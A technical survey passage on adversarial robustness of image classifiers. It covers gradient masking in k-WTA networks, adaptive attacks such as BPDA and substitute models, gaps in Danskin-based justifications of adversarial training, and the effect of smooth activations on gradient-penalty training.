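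| Data and training | ReLU, no attack | ReLU, attacked | k-WTA, no attack | k-WTA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 92.9 | 0.0 | 89.3 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR10, adversarial | 83.5 | 43.6 | 78.9 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR10, TRADES | 79.7 | 49.8 | 76.6 | 55.0 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.1 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 10.2 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 84.2 | 42.7 | 79.9 | 56.9 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 84.7 | 47.4 | 81.6 | 58.3 |

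On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, an ordinarily trained k-WTA network kept 62.2% accuracy under PGD, while the ReLU network kept none.

The network might seem robust only because its gradients are useless to an attacker, a problem called gradient masking. If so, attacks that don't use the network's gradients should do better than attacks that do. Xiao and colleagues tested this with transfer attacks, which create adversarial examples on one network and try them on another. The adversarially trained k-WTA network correctly classified 67.2% of the examples created on an independently trained copy, compared with 51.4% under a direct PGD attack. Xiao and colleagues concluded that attacks using the network's own gradients were still stronger.

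### Averaging over the jumps

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-evaluated thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. They chose k-WTA because it masks gradients on purpose. Earlier work had argued that masking is a fundamental flaw, so a masking defence that worked would have contradicted the common view.

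They first ran PGD with 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the difference between the correct class's score and the next highest score along a random direction, for changes of up to 0.1% of the input. The difference repeatedly stayed roughly constant for a while, then jumped to a new level. This fits the estimate above of one swap per 0.02% in a wide layer.

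Tramèr and colleagues also doubted the transfer test. Two networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal representations, so adversarial examples made for one often fail on the other. In their experience, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

Their remedy was to average over many nearby points. If $f$ is the loss and $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, the average $F(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \delta)]$ is smooth even where $f$ jumps (as long as $f$ doesn't grow too fast). Its gradient is

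$$\nabla F(x) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(x + \delta) - f(x - \delta)\big)\,\delta\big].$$

The formula uses only values of $f$, so we can estimate it from random samples without differentiating anything. The label-only attack by Chen and colleagues in the last section estimates its direction in a similar way.

In the three-unit example, we can average the output over all points within 0.1 of $x$. The slope of this average at $x = 0.05$ is

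$$\frac{f(0.15) - f(-0.05)}{0.2} = \frac{1.7 - (-3.3)}{0.2} = 25.$$

The original slope was $-2$, but the slope of the average is positive, so an attacker who wants a lower output now decreases $x$ and finds the errors.

Tramèr and colleagues propose estimating the gradient from finite differences, as above, but their published formula for the final attack averages gradients from backpropagation at the perturbed points. The two methods agree for a continuous piecewise linear function, but not for one with jumps, because the gradients leave the jumps out. In the example, a quarter of the points have slope 6 and three quarters have slope $-2$, so the average gradient is zero. Averaged gradients may still be useful in a large network if the slopes of neighbouring regions have a common trend, but finite differences are the safer choice.

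The final attack ran for 100 steps with 20,000 random perturbations per step, or about two million evaluations per image, at $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$. It reduced the k-WTA network's accuracy on CIFAR10 from the reported 13.1% to 0% with ordinary training, and from about 50% to 0.16% with adversarial training.

The second result is worse than that of adversarial training with ordinary ReLUs, which gives over 40%. This is probably because adversarial training needs a good attack. Xiao and colleagues trained with eight steps of PGD, which rarely found the worst inputs for a k-WTA network, so the network never learned to classify those inputs correctly. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in several other defences combined with adversarial training.

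### The wrong labels still fill whole regions

The jumps made the gradient useless without changing the labels in the regions between them. Within each region, a k-WTA network is linear, so the continuity argument for ReLU networks applies, and any error inside a region has a small neighbourhood of errors around it unless scores tie exactly. Robustness depends on whether the perturbation ball contains such neighbourhoods, and adding jumps doesn't remove them. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the large fluctuations from the jumps could even create errors where a smoother network would have been confidently right.

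A k-WTA network can also be wrong at a single isolated point, but only through an unusual tie. For example, suppose three units have the values $1$, $1 + x$ and $1 - x$, and only one can win. Unit 1 wins only at $x = 0$, where all three tie and the tie goes to the lowest index. If its output weight is $-5$ and the others are $2$, the output is negative at $x = 0$ and positive everywhere else. As with tied scores in a ReLU network, a tiny change to unit 1's bias makes the error disappear or spread over an interval. Random noise has zero probability of hitting an isolated error, so the success of the averaging attack is good evidence that the errors it found fill regions.

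### Attacks without the defence's gradients

If the errors fill regions, an attacker may be able to find them without the network's gradients. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested this for k-WTA and eight other defences. The attacker sends training images to the defended network and trains a substitute network on those images and the labels returned. The substitute is a small convolutional network with ReLUs, so the attacker can use its gradients to create adversarial examples, which are then submitted to the defended network.

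In almost all cases, k-WTA did about as well as an undefended network or slightly worse, whether the attacker had 1% or all of the training data. In a weaker version, the attacker trains the substitute on the original labels and makes no queries. Against a momentum variant of PGD in this version, the undefended network classified 38.4% of the CIFAR10 adversarial examples correctly and the k-WTA network 38.5%. Against plain PGD, the figures were 45.5% and 48.3%. (Part of the k-WTA network's disadvantage in other tests comes from its lower accuracy on normal images, which Mahmood and colleagues attribute to differences between software libraries.)

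These results are hard to reconcile with those of Xiao and colleagues, who also used transfer attacks without queries. On adversarial examples made with a VGG19 network, their ordinarily trained k-WTA network had 62.6% accuracy and the ReLU network 18.9%. The two groups used different target networks and different substitutes, and it is unclear which difference matters most. But a defence that helps against only some substitutes gives little security, because the attacker chooses the substitute.

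### Smooth substitutes for single components

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a substitute often needs to replace only the component that blocks the gradient, rather than the whole network. They use the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that are missing or incorrect because a component isn't differentiable or the computation is numerically unstable.

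Suppose a defence rounds a pixel $x$ to the nearest tenth before passing it to a network that computes the score $0.9 - 2x$, where a positive score is correct. The pixel $x = 0.42$ is rounded to 0.4, so the score is 0.1. Rounding is constant except where it jumps, so its slope is zero at almost every input and a gradient attack leaves the pixel unchanged. But rounding changes the pixel very little, so the attacker can treat its slope as 1 during backpropagation. The computed slope of the score is then $-2$, and the attacker increases $x$. Once $x$ passes 0.45, it is rounded to 0.5 and the score is $-0.1$. If the attacker can change the pixel by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the network is wrong on the whole interval from 0.45 to 0.52.

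Athalye and colleagues named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker computes the network's output with the original component and uses a smooth approximation only for the gradient. When they also used the approximation for the output, the attack worked much worse, or not at all, against the defences they tried this on. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

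"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks defeated six completely and one partially. One of the six was thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel into a few discrete levels. Under attack, a network that used this encoding without adversarial training fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$.

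Xiao and colleagues argued that BPDA wouldn't work against k-WTA. They knew of no smooth approximation of k-WTA, and they said that even if one existed, its errors would accumulate because the attacker would have to use it in every layer. Tramèr and colleagues left finding such an approximation as an open exercise. Their own attack didn't need one because it smoothed the loss of the whole network instead of smoothing each layer.

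In another defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied, the blocking component was the function $\log(\exp(y))$, applied to the outputs. This equals $y$ in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes its gradient unstable. Removing the function was enough to break the defence.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with gradients.
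- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation ball doesn't make attacks more successful.
- Attacks sometimes fail even when the perturbation has no size limit.

The list isn't complete, and a defence can pass a test because the test was too weak, as k-WTA did with transfer attacks.

Kinks alone don't usually produce these signs. Athalye and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR10 network and found no evidence of masked gradients. The network kept 47% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, close to the original figure.

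## Does adversarial training still go downhill when several attacks tie?

Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to explain the success of adversarial training. Their explanation has a gap at ties, which are parameter values where several different perturbations attain the same maximal loss, and this gap has little to do with ReLU.

For a single training image $x$ with label $y$, write $g(\theta, \delta) = L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$ for the loss under the perturbation $\delta$, and

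$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} g(\theta, \delta)$$

for the worst loss. Danskin's theorem assumes that $\mathcal{S}$ is compact (closed and bounded, for a perturbation ball) and that $g$ has a gradient in $\theta$ that varies continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. If we move the parameters in a direction $h$, the worst loss then changes at the rate

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \delta),$$

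where $\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)$ is the set of all worst perturbations at $\theta$. If there is only one, $\phi$ has a gradient, and it equals the gradient of the ordinary loss on the perturbed image. This is the gradient that adversarial training uses.

Mądry and colleagues derive their Corollary A.2 from this theorem. They claim that if $\bar\delta$ is any worst perturbation, even one tied with others, and $\nabla_\theta g(\theta, \bar\delta)$ is not zero, then stepping against this gradient reduces $\phi$.

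### The wrong direction

The proof sets $h = \nabla_\theta g(\theta, \bar\delta)$. Since $\bar\delta$ is one of the perturbations that attain the maximum, $\phi'(\theta; h) \ge \|h\|^2 > 0$. This is correct, but it shows that the worst loss rises along the gradient $h$, while training moves along $-h$.

For a differentiable function, the slope along $-h$ is minus the slope along $h$, so the distinction wouldn't matter. At a kink it does. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course, gives the example

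$$\max_{\delta \in [-1, 1]} \theta\delta = |\theta|.$$

At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ ties. The perturbation $\delta = 1$ has gradient 1, but a step against that gradient makes $\theta$ negative and increases $|\theta|$. For the training direction $-h$, Danskin's theorem gives only $\phi'(\theta; -h) \ge -\|h\|^2$. This bound limits how fast the worst-case loss can fall but doesn't guarantee that it falls.

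*A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) applies the same argument to the smallest loss over a set of inputs, and proves that the gradient at one minimizer does give a descent direction. Lowering one of the tied losses is enough to lower the minimum, whereas lowering the maximum requires lowering every loss that ties for it.

### Two tied attacks

In Cevher's example, $\theta = 0$ is already the minimum, so no direction could have worked. A single attack can also miss a descent direction that exists. Suppose two perturbations tie, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two parameters are

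$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = (-2, 1).$$

Stepping along $-a$ lowers the first loss at rate 1 but raises the second at rate $-a^\top b = 2$, so the worst loss rises. Stepping along $-b$ lowers the second at rate 5 but raises the first at rate 2. Stepping against the average of the gradients, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, also raises the worst loss, because the first loss rises at rate 0.5.

The right mixture gives $a$ a weight of 0.7 and $b$ a weight of 0.3:

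$$0.7\,a + 0.3\,b = (0.1, 0.3).$$

Stepping against this vector lowers both losses at rate 0.1. It is the shortest vector in the convex hull of $a$ and $b$, which here is the line segment between them. For any number of tied attacks, we can step against the shortest vector $v$ in the convex hull of their gradients. Every tied gradient $c$ satisfies $v^\top c \ge \|v\|^2$, because otherwise moving $v$ slightly toward $c$ would shorten it. Stepping against $v$ therefore lowers every tied loss at a rate of at least $\|v\|^2$. If $v$ is zero, no direction reduces all the tied losses at a positive rate.

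When two attacks with gradients $a$ and $b$ tie, the gradient from just one of them gives a descent direction exactly when $a^\top b$ is positive. Tied attacks on one image share the same correct label, so their gradients may often point in similar directions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### The maximum makes its own kinks

Ties between attacks cause kinks in the worst-case loss even when the network's activations are smooth. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with one input $x = 1$, one parameter $\theta$ and the loss $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$. The attacker can change $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst input is $1 + \varepsilon$ for positive $\theta$ and $1 - \varepsilon$ for negative $\theta$. At $\theta = 0$ all inputs tie, and the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from $(1 - \varepsilon)/2$ on the left to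 $(1 + \varepsilon)/2$ on the right.

With $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, both positive, so gradient descent crosses the kink and continues to the left. With $\varepsilon = 1.2$ the slopes are $-0.1$ and 1.1, so the minimum is at the kink. The attacker can now change the sign of the input, so the loss is lowest when the model ignores the input.

Harmful ties, where the gradients of the worst perturbations differ, nevertheless have measure zero if $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$. Let $\delta^*$ be any worst perturbation at $\theta$. The difference $\phi(\cdot) - g(\cdot, \delta^*)$ is never negative and is zero at $\theta$, so it has a minimum there. If both functions are differentiable at $\theta$, their gradients there must therefore be equal. This is Milgrom and Segal's envelope theorem, which *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) extends to many parameters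 for the training of image generators. At a harmful tie, the gradient of $\phi$ would have to equal two different gradients, so $\phi$ can't be differentiable there. But $\phi$ is locally Lipschitz by Danskin's theorem, so it is differentiable almost everywhere by Rademacher's theorem.

Harmless ties can fill whole regions of parameter space. If a pixel doesn't affect the network's output, for instance because all the units connected to it are off throughout the perturbation ball, perturbations that differ only in that pixel always tie. They also give the same gradient, so it doesn't matter which one the attack finds.

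A random draw of parameters therefore avoids harmful ties, but minimizing the maximum loss over attacks often leads to them. As long as one attack is clearly the worst, training can reduce its loss, often while raising the loss from another. This continues until the two losses are equal, and then training has to balance them.

### Ten steps downhill

Exact ties have measure zero, but training takes steps of finite length, so a near tie can also make the worst loss rise. Suppose the second loss in the example with $a$ and $b$ is lower than the first by a small gap $\gamma$. A step $-\eta a$ raises the second loss by $2\eta$, so the worst loss still rises if $\gamma < 2\eta$. The set of parameters where this happens has positive volume.

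Near-ties, where many different attacks are almost equally strong, seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues attacked images from MNIST and CIFAR10 with PGD, using $10^5$ random starting points for each image. For each image, the final losses were close together with no outliers, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the ball. Mądry and colleagues didn't compare the parameter gradients of these attacks, which would show whether the near-ties are harmful.

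Even in the example with conflicting gradients, ordinary training makes progress over several steps. Let the losses be exactly linear, starting from a tie at zero, and let each step follow $-\eta$ times the gradient of whichever attack is currently worst. The first step uses $a$ and raises the worst loss to $2\eta$. Now the second attack is worst, so the next step uses $b$. Continuing this way, the first ten steps use

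$$a, b, a, a, b, a, a, b, a, a.$$

That is seven steps with $a$ and three with $b$, matching the earlier weights of 0.7 and 0.3. After ten steps the parameters have moved by $-10\eta\,(0.1, 0.3)$, and both losses have fallen by $\eta$. Ten steps against the shortest vector would have led to the same point more directly than ordinary training, during which the worst loss was sometimes above its starting value.

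When the minimum is at a kink, training jumps back and forth across it, as it does with ordinary losses. In the example from Liu and colleagues with $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, a step from just right of zero moves $\theta$ about 0.11 to the left, and $\theta$ then takes about eleven small steps to return. The worst loss stays within about 0.01 of its minimum.

If the loss is convex in the parameters, the gradient at any one worst perturbation is a subgradient of the worst-case loss $\phi$, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes. A step against a subgradient may raise $\phi$, but a short enough step still brings the parameters closer to the minimum. Neural network losses aren't convex in the parameters, but if the network is smooth, the gradient at an exact worst perturbation belongs to the Clarke subdifferential of $\phi$, so the convergence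 theory of Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues appears to apply. If so, training with suitably shrinking learning rates and bounded parameters approaches Clarke critical points of $\phi$, even though individual steps can increase it.

### Attacks that miss the maximum

These arguments assume that the attack finds a worst-case perturbation. Liang and colleagues discuss a version of Danskin's theorem for losses that are only locally Lipschitz, and stress that getting an element of the subdifferential requires a truly optimal perturbation. At a suboptimal perturbation, the parameter gradient can be zero, which stops training.

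The loss $\theta\delta^2$, with $\theta = 1$ and $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1, is largest at $\delta = \pm 1$, where it equals 1. Reducing $\theta$ would lower this maximum. But an attack that starts at $\delta = 0$ stays there because the input gradient is zero. The parameter gradient $\delta^2$ is then zero too, so $\theta$ never changes. A random start prevents this particular failure.

Because PGD finds only local maxima, Mądry and colleagues propose applying the theorem to a smaller set $\mathcal{S}'$ of perturbations in which the local maximum is the global one. The step then reduces the worst loss in $\mathcal{S}'$, provided that no harmful tie occurs there. This is always true if $\mathcal{S}'$ contains only the attack that PGD found, but the guarantee doesn't cover other attacks. In the example with $a$ and $b$, if $\mathcal{S}'$ contains only the first attack, stepping along $-a$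 lowers the loss for that attack but raises it for the second.

With ReLUs, even an exact attack can land on a point where the loss isn't differentiable in the parameters. Let the loss be $1 - |x' - \theta|$, where $\theta$ is a parameter and the attacker picks $x'$ between $-1$ and 1. For any fixed $x'$, the loss has a kink only at $\theta = x'$. But the worst input is $x' = \theta$, so the attack lands on the kink for every $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1. The remark that the problematic points have measure zero therefore doesn't cover an attacker whose choice of input depends on the parameters.

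PGD almost never lands exactly on this kink, but the parameter gradient near it is misleading. If the attack stops just below $\theta$, the computed slope is $-1$ and gradient descent raises $\theta$, while if it stops just above, the slope is 1 and gradient descent lowers $\theta$. Yet the worst loss is 1 for all $\theta$ in this range. Suppose $\theta = 0.3$ and the attack finds $x' = 0.28$. Raising $\theta$ to 0.35 reduces the loss on this input from 0.98 to 0.93, but a new attack can again reach a loss close to 1. So to measure progress, we have to attack the network again after each update.

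Failing to find strong attacks can reduce robustness far more than ties do. Cevher shows results for a CIFAR10 network trained with one-step FGSM attacks. Its accuracy against ten-step PGD was 42.64% at its best point during training but only 1.49% at the end, when its accuracy against FGSM was still 94.22%. A network trained with ten-step PGD fell only from 46.74% to 39.90% against PGD.

The attack can also maximize the wrong quantity. In an example from Cevher, one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the network misclassifies the input. Another gives the correct class 0.26 and the three wrong classes at most 0.25 each, so the network still classifies it correctly. The cross-entropy loss is 0.71 in the first case and 1.35 in the second, so an attack that maximizes this loss selects the harmless perturbation. Reducing the worst cross-entropy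 loss is therefore not quite the same as reducing the number of errors.

### Training with several attacks at once

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to Corollary A.2 and proposes a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). DDi computes several strong perturbations per image instead of one and combines their gradients into a direction that should lower the loss for each perturbation. In the example with $a$ and $b$, such a method would have to find the weights 0.7 and 0.3.

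A finite number of attacks may still miss one that ties with them, and each extra attack takes more compute. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR10, which takes eight forward and backward passes per image including the training step. Ten separate attacks of this kind would take about 80 passes, plus the time to find the weights.

Latorre and colleagues report that DDi gave better directions than PGD in their experiments. On CIFAR10, training was more stable and robustness increased faster early on, though the abstract of their accepted manuscript limits the faster increase to networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization. Ordinary PGD training still performed better on networks with ReLU and batch normalization, a common type, even though the corollary is wrong. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this.

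Part of DDi's effect may not come from the descent direction. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied DDi to text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. On film reviews, the DDi-trained network had 61.07% accuracy under a word-level attack, compared with 20.42% for an ordinarily trained network and 26.70% for one trained with PGD.

But the DDi network was almost always nearly 100% confident, and Raina and colleagues traced this to a step that normalizes the gradient. When they added gradient normalization to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, accuracy under the same attack rose to 53.03%. Dividing the ordinary network's scores by a small constant raised that accuracy to 59.29% without changing the label it gives any input. This is gradient masking, because extreme confidence prevents the attacker from seeing which changes help. Most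 of the apparent robustness disappeared once the attacker corrected the confidence.

This result doesn't transfer directly to images, where attacks work differently, but it shows that comparisons of DDi and PGD training should use the same normalization for both. Otherwise we can't tell whether an improvement comes from combining several attacks.

### Gradient scattering

Ties also make the parameter gradient unstable. Near a harmful tie, a tiny change in the parameters can make a different attack the worst, and the gradient jumps. Liu and colleagues call this gradient scattering and bound the size of the jump. They assume that for a fixed input, the gradient changes by at most $L_{\theta\theta}$ times the change in the parameters, and that for fixed parameters it changes by at most $L_{\theta x}$ times the change in the input. Then

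$$\|\nabla \phi(\theta_1) - \nabla \phi(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

The last term appears because the two worst inputs both lie in the perturbation ball, so they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. It doesn't shrink when $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ move closer together. The bound can't be improved in general. In the example with the loss $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$, the gradient at $\theta = 0$ changes at rate $\frac{1}{2}$ with the input, so the bound on the jump is $\varepsilon$, which equals the actual jump.

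The second theorem by Liu and colleagues is about stochastic gradient descent with a small constant step size. After enough steps, the probability that the gradient is longer than $\gamma \varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ is less than

$$\frac{4}{\gamma^2 - 2\gamma + 4} \qquad \text{for } \gamma \ge 2.$$

With $\gamma = 4$ this is one third, and with $\gamma = 10$ about 5%. With $\gamma = 2$ it is 1, so the theorem doesn't limit how often gradients shorter than $2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$ occur. Without an attacker, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the gradient goes to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks keep the gradients from vanishing, but an upper bound only allows this and can't prove it. The one-parameter example shows that it can happen, because with $\varepsilon = 1.2$ the slope is never between $-0.1$ and 1.1 near the minimum.

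ReLU networks violate the assumption about $L_{\theta\theta}$ because their gradients jump even without an attacker. Liu and colleagues argue in an appendix that the scattering still increases with $\varepsilon$.

Their experiments used a small convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet18 on CIFAR10. With larger perturbation balls, training had more trouble leaving the region around its random start, gradients stayed large in the final stage, and the minima were sharper. This fits the theory, but it isn't direct evidence of jumps in the gradient. They measured sharpness with the largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves between kinks and has no finite value at a jump. Larger perturbations also make the task harder, which could slow training even without jumps.

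One remedy is to vary $\varepsilon$ during training, starting with small values and then repeatedly raising and lowering it. This produced more robust networks than a constant $\varepsilon$, was less sensitive to the learning rate and took no extra computing time. It doesn't remove the ties at the final $\varepsilon$, so it probably helps by making the early stages of training easier.

### Sparse attacks and smoothed losses

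Ties are especially important for sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels but may change them a lot. For a linear score with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, an attacker who can change one pixel by up to 1 can lower the score by at most $\max_i |w_i|$, while one who can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ can lower it by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$.

Suppose the weights are non-negative and must sum to 1. The second attacker then always lowers the score by $\varepsilon$. Equal weights of $1/n$ are the best defence against the first attacker, because they minimize the most it can gain from any single pixel. All $n$ pixels tie at this optimum. With two pixels, the best weights are 0.5 and 0.5. If training responds to an attack on the first pixel by lowering its weight to 0.45, the other weight must rise to 0.55, and the attacker switches to the second pixel and does more damage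 than before.

Each attack by the sparse attacker also provides little information for training, because it involves only one pixel, while an attack on all pixels provides information about every weight. If training uses only one quick attack per update, it may keep correcting for whichever pixel the attacker chose last.

We can soften the ties by smoothing the loss. Instead of the largest of the losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ under $n$ different attacks, training can minimize

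$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta \ell_i}.$$

The smoothed maximum $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\beta \ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss under attack $i$, is at least the largest loss and exceeds it by at most $(\log n)/\beta$. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients for all $n$ attacks, with weights proportional to $e^{\beta \ell_i}$. When one attack becomes slightly stronger than another, the weights change gradually, so the gradient no longer jumps.

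For the two attacks with gradients $a$ and $b$, gradient descent on the smoothed loss settles into a steady decrease, with the first loss larger than the second by $\log(7/3)/\beta$, or about 0.08 for $\beta = 10$. This gap gives $a$ a weight of 0.7 and $b$ a weight of 0.3. A larger $\beta$ brings the smoothed loss closer to the true maximum, but it makes the gradient change more sharply near a tie, so training needs smaller steps. Smoothing also requires the losses for many attacks, which takes a lot of computation when the attacker can choose among thousands of pixels.

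### Why ordinary training works anyway

Adversarial training remains one of the most effective ways to make networks robust, according to *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Cevher, who helped disprove the corollary, says in his lecture that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply when the attack is inexact, but that training works well empirically, at least against the type of perturbation used in training.

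The ten-step example suggests that training can work without every step going downhill, as long as it attacks the network again after each step and the steps are small enough for errors to average out. The loss curves from Mądry and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR10, the adversarial loss dropped sharply whenever they reduced the learning rate, as we would expect if training had been jumping back and forth across ties. But random mini-batches cause similar drops in ordinary training, so we can't tell from the curves how much ties contribute.

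A more direct test would attack the same training image from many starting points and compute the inner products between the resulting parameter gradients. If they are nearly always positive, single-attack steps usually go downhill and ties hardly matter. If many are negative, training depends on averaging over several steps, and methods such as DDi can help more.

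## Do smooth activations make networks more robust?

Smoothing can remove the kinks inside a network as well as the ties between attacks. To remove the kinks, we replace ReLU with a similar activation that has no corner. In published comparisons, the effect of this change on accuracy under attack ranges from a gain of 24 percentage points to a loss of 10. The largest gains occur when training has to differentiate a gradient.

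### Where ReLU keeps its curvature

ReLU consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Yet the slope rises from 0 to 1, and the whole rise happens at that one point. Softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, spreads the rise out:

$$s_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right), \qquad s_\beta'(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta x}}.$$

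The slope of softplus also rises from 0 to 1, so the area under its second derivative is 1 for every $\beta$. About 90% of this area lies within $3/\beta$ of zero. The second derivative is largest at $x = 0$, where it equals $\beta/4$. The difference between softplus and ReLU is also largest there, where it equals $(\log 2)/\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Largest difference from ReLU | Peak second derivative | Width of the strip with 90% of the area |
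|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 0.00069 | 250 | 0.0059 |

As $\beta$ grows, the values of softplus converge to those of ReLU. The peak of softplus's second derivative grows without limit, while the area under that derivative stays at 1. But ReLU's second derivative, computed point by point, is zero at almost every point, so the area under it is 0.

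This missing area matters when we average. Suppose we add noise $u$, uniform between $-1$ and 1, to the input of a ReLU. For $x$ between $-1$ and 1, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{ReLU}(x + u)\big] = \frac{(1 + x)^2}{4},$$

which has second derivative $\frac{1}{2}$. If we first differentiate twice and then average, we get 0. The kink is a null set, but it accounts for all of the curvature.

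Integrating the second derivative across a kink doesn't give the change in slope, because the slope jumps there. Similarly, integrating the gradient of a k-WTA network doesn't give the change in its output when the output jumps.

PGD and ordinary training steps use only first derivatives, so the missing curvature doesn't enter their formulas. It may not matter much for describing attacks either. In *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022) assume that an attack hardly changes which units are on, so all the curvature comes from the loss function, not the network. They report that attacks predicted this way closely matched real ones on sixteen ReLU networks.

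### Penalizing the input gradient

Some training methods do need second derivatives. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ and the loss is nearly linear over that range, the loss rises by at most about $\varepsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Training can add this quantity to the loss on normal images instead of searching for attacks. To reduce it, the software has to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the parameters.

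With ReLU, the derivative of the gradient penalty with respect to the network's parameters leaves out the effect of switching a unit on or off. Let the loss be $\text{ReLU}(x - b)$ with $x = 0.5$ and $b = 0.3$. Raising $b$ above 0.5 would reduce the loss's slope in $x$ from 1 to 0. But the slope is 1 for every $b$ below 0.5, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to $b$ is zero, and gradient descent on the penalty leaves $b$ unchanged.

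With softplus and $\beta = 10$, the slope in $x$ is 0.88 and changes at rate $-1.05$ as $b$ increases, so gradient descent on the penalty raises $b$. With $\beta = 100$, this rate is only about $-2 \times 10^{-7}$. A smooth activation therefore helps only if its strip of curvature is wide enough to contain the data.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested such a penalty on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took a trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and replaced its ReLUs with one of two smooth activations, GELU, $x\Phi(x)$, or SiLU, $x/(1 + e^{-x})$. The swap reduced accuracy to 0%, so they retrained the network for three epochs. They retrained the ReLU version equally long for fairness. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs, either with the penalty or on adversarial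 examples from three-step PGD. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly, with attacks changing each pixel value by up to 4/255.

| Training | Activation | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.34 | 32.64 |
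| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.58 | 33.40 |

With the smooth activations, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training, but it failed with ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the gradient of a ReLU network not being differentiable. The gradient is differentiable at almost every point, but its derivative there doesn't include the gradient's jumps. The ReLU penalty can still shrink the weights of active units, which may be why accuracy without an attack fell so far, though they didn't test this.

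All three activations used the same penalty strength and training recipe, which may also have suited ReLU poorly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks failed with too high an initial learning rate, or with an optimizer that doesn't adapt its step sizes. A weaker penalty or a different schedule might therefore have improved ReLU's result.

On a Swin transformer, which has smooth activations, the penalty gave 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training. It took about 63% as much computing time as adversarial training. Small gradients can be a sign of gradient masking, but AutoAttack includes attacks that don't use gradients, and accuracy fell toward zero as the perturbation ball grew, as expected without masking.

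Another way to recover the missing curvature is to compare the loss at two points some distance apart. In the example with $b = 0.3$, the average slope between 0.2 and 0.5 is $(0.2 - 0)/0.3 \approx 0.67$. This slope falls as $b$ rises, so gradient descent moves $b$ in the right direction. The two points have to be on opposite sides of the kink, since the average slope between 0.5 and 0.8 is 1 and doesn't change when $b$ shifts slightly.

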